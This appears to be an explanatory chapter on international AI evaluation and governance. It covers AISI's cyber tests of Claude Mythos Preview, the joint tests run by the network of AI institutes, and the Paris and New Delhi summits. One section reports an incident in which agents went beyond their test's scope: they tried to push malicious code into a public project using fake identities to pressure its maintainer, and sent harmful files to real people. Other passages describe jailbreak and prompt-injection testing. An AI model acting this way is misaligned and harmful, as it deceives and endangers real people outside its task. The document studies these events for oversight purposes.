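In April 2026 UK AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, could carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, called capture the flag, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025.

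These tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack combines many of them. AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

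The simulation was easier to attack than a well-protected company would be, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it network access, but AISI could not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers it had to get through first, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with the equipment.

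Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that, with both simulations completed, AISI was building harder ones with active defences.

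### Agents that left the test

The tests themselves created risk that summer. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system during a cyber evaluation. Staff found that an AI agent had been acting against real people on the open internet, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI published its *Incident Report* in August.

The evaluation compared an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

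In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

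AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off unrelated parts of the internet, because it considered such instructions unnecessary for models trained to behave well. It also had no system monitoring the runs as they happened.

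The incident shows that agents can go out of bounds under permissive conditions, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), but these percentages are not reliable estimates of a rate because the runs were not independent. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort. AISI also could not tell to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

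AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun adding live monitoring. It also planned an independent review by METR. Until that review appears, the public account comes from the organisation that made the mistakes. Still, AISI named two developers' models in an embarrassing report while relying on those developers for access. This is some evidence that its dependence has not silenced it, but AISI may still hold back other findings.

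### New names and new remits

By the time of these tests, the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. In February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute and focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took the change to mean that the institute would not work on biased algorithms or freedom of speech. Most of its work on dangerous capabilities fitted either name.

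The American institute changed more substantially. The Biden administration had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would evaluate and "enhance US innovation" while keeping AI systems secure. The Commerce Department also assigned it to represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In October 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

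CAISI's new remit is in tension with international testing. Other governments may want shared tests partly so that they can base rules on them, and CAISI's instructions include resisting foreign rules that burden American companies. It can still help develop tests, but it has a reason to be careful about the rules they might lead to.

### How the network formed

In Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a shared ambition to connect their institutes. Technical staff first met as a network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having endorsed the Seoul text, and two countries that had endorsed it, Germany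 and Italy, did not join. Some members had no institute yet and sent another government office.

The members also issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. NIST's fact sheet on the launch lists more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images and recordings made by AI.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's evolving priorities, while *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) presented it as part of a wider trend. The new name did fit the members' earlier work, since their joint tests had been mostly about how to measure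 AI.

| Joint exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading and multilingual questions | 14 |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 699 prompts covering five kinds of harm | 10 |
| July 2025 | Two unnamed models as agents, two more for hacking | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks, 119 hacking tasks | 9 |

### Why the same test gave different results

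In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. They chose easy tests because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn about the model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores.

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
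|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to differences in how long the model's answers could be and how the software extracted the final number. A model that reasons correctly can still lose the point if the software cuts off its answer before the last line. After the teams fixed these problems, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

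The reading scores differed for another reason. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave only basic ones. Instructions matter here because the score, called F1, combines precision (how much of the answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it includes):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

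Suppose the right answer is "Bletchley Park" and the model writes "at Bletchley Park in England". Two of its five words match, so precision is 0.4, and recall is 1 because nothing is missing. F1 is then 0.8 / 1.4, or 0.57. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible could raise F1 to 1 without improving its understanding of the text.

Both the American and British scores are valid. The American method better estimates the most the model can do, which is what a tester looking for dangerous abilities wants to know, while the British method better estimates what a casual user would get. But if governments had agreed on a threshold of 80 for this test, the same model would have crossed it in the American test and stayed below it in the British and Singaporean ones. The Seoul ministers' plan for shared thresholds first needed agreement on such details of testing.

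### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise tested safety across languages, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to a version of the results that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented in Paris in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

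The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Singapore ran both models in those languages and English. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable, and a third AI model judged them separately.

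On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Results were usually a little worse in other languages than in English. Jailbreaks drew unacceptable answers most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Unexpectedly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

The AI judge was not reliable enough to replace people. It disagreed with them on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often a model began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. An institute that relied on it would have overestimated the models' safety.

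Translation also caused trouble. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's team, which checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. Most results also came from a single run in each language, with few people checking them, and Vij and colleagues treat them only as indications.

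### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one led by Singapore and the other by Britain.

Singapore's part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, while others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools. Averaged across languages, one model passed 46% of the tasks and the other 23%, far below the scores in the previous exercise.

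An agent could score badly without doing anything dangerous, because in some of the innocent tasks it failed if it refused to help or could not use its tools. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks ended in such failures of execution. Seah and colleagues recommend separate scores for each kind of task. The two AI judges did worse than in the second exercise, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

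In the British part, the institutes examined how the set-up of a hacking test affects its result. They ran two more models on an easier set of 79 tasks and a harder one of 40, with ten attempts at each task, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of task set affected the results most. In one group of runs, the models solved 57% and 68% of the easier tasks but 8% and 11% of the harder ones. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped.

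A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choices are. Raising it clearly hurt one model but not the other, probably because the second had other settings that limited unlikely choices. So two institutes could report the same temperature and still get different results.

Reading the transcripts revealed simpler mistakes. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A government that hadn't read the transcripts might have counted those failures as evidence that the model was harmless.

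During this exercise the institutes also noticed that agents sometimes mishandled private data even when no one was attacking them. Singapore and South Korea followed this up on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, to test whether agents recognise which data is sensitive and who should see it.

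### Who controls the tests

Institutes can take part in a joint test without having an equal say in it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the analysis tools.

Kenya is the clearest example of a limited role. In the second exercise, its staff judged and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring system. Canada had no documented model runs either, so national wealth cannot fully explain the difference. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the documents whether the two countries had wanted a larger role.

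The division of work may affect the quality of the tests. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India's government had announced its own institute in January 2025, but India was not a member of the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring. Adan and colleagues say that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control, though they do not claim that this caused the errors. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test.

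### What common methods can and cannot do

The first exercise is the best argument for common methods. If the American and Singaporean institutes had not compared code, they could have argued about a 6.5-point difference that came from their software. Common methods also let a small institute rely on a larger one's results instead of repeating the work. Tests that rival governments trust can also provide the reassurance needed in a stag hunt.

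In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out points of agreement among members of the network. They agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for and whether it measures a model's best performance or its ordinary use, and should publish enough for others to repeat the test. They had not settled how much to reveal about tests for dangerous abilities, since the details could help someone misuse a model.

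The institutes issued their first joint guidance later that year, when they met in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is meant for independent testers and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and find errors.

Institutes need common methods to compare results, but they also need some different tests to catch each other's mistakes. If every institute uses a task with the wrong file name, for example, they will all get the same wrong result.

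The network has no authority over developers or its own members. Its guidance takes effect only if a tester chooses to follow it or a government writes it into law. This limits what the network can do about a company that refuses testing, but its methods are still useful, especially to the EU's AI Office, which needs sound tests because it can impose fines.

China's absence from the network is harder to work around. The institutes can download and test open-weight Chinese models without Beijing's help, but they cannot access unreleased models or learn how Chinese testers judge them. The Bletchley testing statement, which China did not join, left the same gap.

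The network also depends on the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The American institute helped lead the first joint exercise. The United States took no part in the third, although that exercise used hacking-test software from CAISI. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise by the network after the third. AISI still listed the United States as a member in 2026.

American withdrawal would not end British testing, because AISI gets its access to models from the companies that develop them. It tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol under such arrangements. But there is no record of most other members having comparable access, and every model named in the first two joint exercises was available for anyone to download.

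## The Paris and New Delhi summits of 2025 and 2026

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron chaired it with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. More than 1,000 people took part, compared with about 150 at Bletchley, and frontier risk was only one of several subjects. The network of AI safety institutes presented its test of safeguards in ten languages there. A year later India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which combined a diplomatic meeting with a public exhibition that drew more than 500,000 people.

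### Why France widened the agenda

In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French organisers said they were responding to what people wanted. They reported consulting 800 companies and civil society organisations. Respondents said they did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance. The organisers also hoped to move the discussion "from science fiction to reality" by showing AI already in use, including 50 projects in the public interest.

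France also wanted investment. A background note from the Élysée (2025), the French president's office, set out a strategy to attract AI investors to Europe and help European companies become international "champions". Macron told the summit that French nuclear power could supply the electricity AI companies needed. He also said that Europe was too slow for investors and should simplify its rules. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. The release encouraged other governments to back their own national champions, and France already had a candidate in Mistral.

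Safety remained part of the preparations. A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups spent seven months mapping AI governance, from technical standards to safety frameworks, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier.

### The Paris statement

The signatories agreed on six priorities:

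- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- sustainability
- better coordination of international governance

The Paris summit's statement welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, a subject no earlier summit had discussed, and supported creating a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

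Only one short paragraph of the Paris statement deals mainly with safety. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the companies' voluntary commitments, under which the first safety frameworks were due by the opening of the Paris meeting. They promise further work on transparency and "information integrity", which includes false content, but do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They are more definite about the United Nations, reaffirming a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel there.

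The list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Some reports, including Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025), counted 61 countries. The 58 include 22 of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, among them China and India. The six missing are Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British and American absences attracted the most attention.

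### The British and American refusals

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text but felt it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, used almost the same words in a letter five months later. Both the spokesperson and Twycross pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

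The complaint about governance has some basis, because the signatories wanted to align existing efforts and avoid duplication but did not say which organisation should do what. The complaint about security is harder to judge. Digital Watch's copy of the statement, *AI Action Summit* (2025), opens with a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain had accepted the same limit at Bletchley. But national security also includes threats from terrorists and criminals, and the Paris statement has nothing like the Bletchley passage on cybersecurity and biotechnology.

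Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The government objected mostly to omissions, so it may not have opposed any particular sentence. But Britain had endorsed all three Seoul texts, which also left a great deal out. Downing Street denied that Britain was following Washington, and BusinessCloud quoted a spokesperson as saying, "This isn't about the US."

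The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The best available guide to them is Vice President J. D. Vance's speech at the summit. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill AI "just as it's taking off" and opposed an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also warned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states. DW quotes him as saying that partnering with such states "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", which many listeners took as a reference to China.

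If Vance's speech reflects the reasons for the US refusal to sign, Washington probably disliked the statement's support for global governance. China's signature may also have been a factor. Macron had some sympathy with Vance's complaint about regulation. In his closing address, he too called for less red tape, but said some regulation was necessary for trust.

Britain had asked for more clarity on global governance, while the United States seemed to want less global governance. A revised text could hardly have satisfied both, yet both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later.

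### The funds and bodies launched in Paris

Governments and companies used the summit to announce projects of their own.

| Project | Main backers | Announced amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI | France and other governments, including Germany, India and Kenya; foundations and companies | $400 million | Datasets and open-source tools for public use |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI | France, two UN agencies, 37 technology companies | – | Reducing AI's environmental impact |
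| ROOST | Discord, OpenAI, Roblox | – | Free tools to detect child sexual abuse material |
| InvestAI | European Commission | €200 billion | AI investment, including €20 billion for four very large computing centres |
| EU AI Champions Initiative | More than 60 European companies | €150 billion | AI businesses and infrastructure in Europe |
| Investment in France | Private investors and the United Arab Emirates | Nearly €110 billion | Mostly data centres and other infrastructure |

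Current AI was the main new fund for the public-interest work the organisers had promoted. Its $400 million was less than half of 1% of the investment announced for France alone. None of the investment plans depended on the Paris statement, and a government could sign the statement without contributing to any of them.

### Why India wanted a summit about impact

India was the first host from the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In Paris, Modi had called for everyone to have access to AI, particularly people in those countries. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describes an effort to move the discussion from how companies build frontier models to how people use them in farming, health care, education and government. According to the collection, India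 also wanted to offer a "third way" between the competing visions of the major AI powers.

This agenda gave India more influence than the Bletchley one. No Indian company had signed the Seoul commitments, so a summit about frontier developers would mostly have concerned foreign firms. India could speak with more authority about using AI across a large population with many languages. It also had a strong commercial interest in attracting data centres. Singh and colleagues report that India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity.

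Delegations from more than 100 countries attended the New Delhi summit, including 22 heads of state or government. According to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, neither the United States nor China sent its head of state or government, and the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year.

### The seven pillars of the New Delhi Declaration

India organised the summit around seven "chakras", or pillars. Each has its own section in the declaration and at least one voluntary project. The table follows the Embassy of India, Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

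| Pillar | What the signatories support | Main voluntary project |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Affordable access to connectivity and AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption of AI, including open-source applications | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security, industry-led measures and technical solutions | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks |
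| Science | Better access to research infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | Cooperation on services that help people take part in society | A platform for sharing methods |
| Human capital | AI skills, education and training for officials | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Principles for resilient and efficient AI |

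For most of these projects, the signatories "take note", which in diplomacy means acknowledging something without necessarily supporting it. A government could therefore endorse the declaration without joining anything on the list. Singh and colleagues report, for example, that only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter.

The Global AI Impact Commons records what AI systems have achieved and the money, staff and technology they needed, so that officials elsewhere can judge whether the systems would work for them. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. Courts in some African countries are now trying it because it needs few resources and suits courts with a common-law tradition.

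Singh and colleagues recommend that the Commons also include failures, since a collection of only successes gives officials little warning of what can go wrong. They also say it needs permanent funding and staff to stay up to date. Carnegie India disclosed that it had helped develop the project, which makes these doubts somewhat more credible.

### Safety in the New Delhi text

The word "safety" does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration and 6 in the Paris statement. The Paris figure matches the text only if it includes two uses of "safe". Word counts are a crude measure, but the contents of the documents also moved away from safety.

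In the section on secure and trusted AI, the signatories recognise the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They say it remains important to understand AI's "potential security aspects", but do not explain what those are. The declaration does not mention misuse for weapons, loss of control, risk thresholds or testing by governments. The closest it comes to the earlier work on evaluation is the Trusted AI Commons, which is meant to provide tools and benchmarks that any country can adapt.

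India had not dropped the subject entirely. One of the summit's working groups was called "Safe and Trusted AI", and according to Singh and colleagues it proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. The Council of the European Union circulated the draft declaration to EU governments on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met (*AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). By then, "safe" had become "secure" and the project had its present name. The draft's wording is almost identical to the final version, so the discussions in New Delhi had little effect on the text.

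### How many countries endorsed it

The dated official counts of endorsements rose from 88 to 91 in three days. The Indian government announced 88 endorsements on 21 February, the day after the summit ended. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, said these came from 86 countries and two international organisations.

On 24 February the official total was 91, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The total comprised 89 countries and two organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The embassy's list has 89 names, counting the two organisations, because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. By April, Singh and colleagues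 counted 92 countries plus the two organisations.

The embassy's list includes 51 of the 58 countries that signed in Paris. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand are among the seven missing, which is awkward for a declaration meant to represent the Global South. The other 36 countries on the list, which had not signed in Paris, include Britain, the United States, Russia, Iran and Cuba. These governments disagree on many issues, but they could endorse the same text partly because it required little of them.

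### The companies' commitments

Thirteen companies from India and abroad signed a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. None of the signatories it names is Chinese.

Under the first commitment, companies are to publish by the next summit anonymised, combined data on how people use their AI systems, which could help governments study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. If the data showed that accountants in one country had started using AI for routine work, for instance, its government could review accountancy training. The second commitment is to improve tests of how well models work in different languages, cultures and local settings. The Asia Group expects companies to report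 their progress through existing channels, such as the one the G7 created under its Hiroshima process.

Neither commitment directly addresses severe risks or includes anything like the promise to halt that companies made in Seoul. Better multilingual testing could still make models safer, because the AI safety institutes had found that safeguards were often a little weaker in languages other than English. But companies will find these weaknesses only if they test for harmful answers as well as useful ones.

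Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, said it was a good sign to have any commitments at all, and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

### Why Britain and the United States signed in New Delhi

The two declarations differ most on the subjects that had divided governments in Paris.

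| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | No mention of either, or of global governance |
| Safety | One short paragraph, with praise for Bletchley and Seoul | No use of the word; a section on "secure and trusted" AI |
| National sovereignty | Countries should have ownership of their own strategies | Cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
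| National security | Nothing specific; civil uses only | "Potential security aspects", with no details |
| Market power | Avoid market concentration | No mention |
| Human rights | AI should be based on human rights | No mention |
| Use of the word "voluntary" | Once | Ten times |

These changes largely explain the American decision. The New Delhi text contains no support for UN governance and refers repeatedly to voluntary projects, so the United States could sign it while still opposing international oversight. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, opposed such oversight at the summit. He told the delegates that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology, and offered them American systems to build on.

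Washington also had reasons to support the host. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to reduce dependence on China for minerals, chips and other technology. The two countries also announced a partnership in which both promised regulation that favours growth. The Americans signed in New Delhi despite China's endorsement, so China's signature alone probably does not explain their refusal in Paris.

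The British decision is harder to explain. Britain had criticised the Paris statement for being unclear about global governance and weak on national security, but the New Delhi text does not address global governance and is even vaguer about national security. Its emphasis on "security" matched AISI's new name and focus, but that section does not address the hard questions that Britain had said were missing.

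Britain may have changed its standard for joining, or the reasons it gave in Paris may have been incomplete. It also made the same choice as the United States at both summits. Two decisions are too few to show that Britain was following the United States, but staying out would have been more conspicuous in New Delhi than in Paris, because every other G7 country had endorsed the New Delhi text.

### Investment and policy in New Delhi

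Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and other advanced technology in India over the next two years. The money was to come mainly from companies, which made their own plans for commercial reasons, and was not part of the declaration.

The two largest pledges were $110 billion over seven years from Reliance Industries and $100 billion by 2035 from the Adani Group. Together they exceed $200 billion, but over a much longer period than Vaishnaw's. If both companies spread their spending evenly, they would invest only a little over $50 billion in the first two years. The Asia Group notes that some other headline figures were not new, since Microsoft's $50 billion was an existing plan for the whole Global South and Google was repeating an earlier promise of a $15 billion AI centre.

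National policy influenced such decisions more than the summit declaration did. India's 2026 budget introduced a long tax holiday for cloud companies that use data centres in the country. The declaration contains no tax rules, spending targets or obligation to build anything.

Some of the investment may also conflict with the declaration's principles on resource-efficient AI. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that data centres in India used 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and will use 358 billion in 2030. Most of the centres are in cities that are already short of water. The government endorsed the principles but has no binding rule that would make investors follow them. Indian law does not explicitly require a full environmental assessment for data centres, and the government's guidelines on their energy use are only advisory.

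### The argument over the wider agenda

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". Campaigners worried about everyday harms had used the same phrase about Bletchley for almost the opposite reason. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, was also disappointed with Paris.

The timing of the first full International AI Safety Report strengthens their complaint. It came out twelve days before the Paris summit, yet the signatories did not mention it in their statement. After New Delhi, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, told Nolan that people had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". None of those risks appeared in the official outcome.

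Supporters of the wider agenda are concerned about who had been left out. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a speech against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Singh and colleagues argue that access and development are legitimate aims of international cooperation and should not have to wait until governments have settled questions of safety. In Paris, the head of an international union federation warned that AI could become another "engine of inequality", a concern that had little place on the Bletchley agenda.

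Access to AI also depends on who controls it. Nolan reported that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. In New Delhi, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that every government and hospital needed control of the "turn-on and turn-off button" for the AI it relied on. Yoshua Bengio agreed that countries needed an alternative if they could not trust their foreign suppliers.

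The two aims can support each other. During the New Delhi summit, 15 research institutions, many of them from India, Africa and Latin America, launched a network for safety research suited to developing countries. These institutions could find failures that British or American testers would miss. But the aims also compete for leaders' limited time and for space in short summit texts, and CSIS had pointed out after the Seoul summit that many other forums already covered AI and growth. Some critics therefore want a separate track for frontier AI.

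Progress on access was also modest. The New Delhi signatories agreed that access to AI should be affordable, but they did not promise poorer countries any money or computing power. Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund for AI, but the fund remained a proposal. According to Nolan, some who had hoped that middle powers would form a coalition to challenge American and Chinese dominance left disappointed.

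More signatures do little to reassure rivals if signing is easy. In the stag hunt described earlier, state A should be careful only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that B will be careful too. Suppose A puts that chance at 40%. If B would sign a declaration whether it planned to be careful or to rush, its signature gives A no evidence of its plans, and A's estimate stays at 40%.

Now suppose the text includes inspections, and that B would sign it 90% of the time if it planned to be careful but only 30% of the time if it planned to rush. If B signs, A's estimate of the chance that B plans to be careful rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), or about 67%, which is enough for A to be careful. A text with such conditions would probably attract far fewer than 91 endorsements, but each one would tell other governments more about the signer's plans.

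## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

The governments that signed the Paris statement reaffirmed a commitment to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations. An advisory body that Guterres convened in 2023 had first recommended a panel. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the present panel the direct product of that recommendation.

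In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology attached to the broader Pact for the Future. In it, they decided to create a panel of scientists that would assess the evidence on AI and a dialogue in which governments and others would discuss how to govern it. Diplomats then spent several months in New York negotiating how the two bodies would work, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025).

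The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 UN members has one vote, adopted the resulting resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States could have forced a vote but did not. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that on the same day the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics.

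### The scientific panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

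Guterres put the number of candidates for the panel at more than 2,600 in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The UN's digital office and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, reviewed the candidates. Guterres then recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The members chose Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, under a rule that requires one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

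The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Seventeen of those countries, including Russia, Iran and Pakistan, did not attend the Bletchley summit. Eight members are from Africa, whereas only three African countries attended Bletchley.

The panel must produce one report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and may add briefs on particular subjects. It reviews existing research and has no mandate to test models. Its reports should be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", and neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI. The panel's work on biological and chemical weapons can therefore cover what a terrorist might do with a model, but not what an army might do.

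The panel's position is not very secure. The UN has to support it from existing resources and voluntary donations, and Guterres began the press conference for its first report by discussing member states that do not pay their dues in full. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel and the dialogue when it reviews the Compact in the session that starts in September 2027, well before the panel members' term ends.

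### The vote of February 2026

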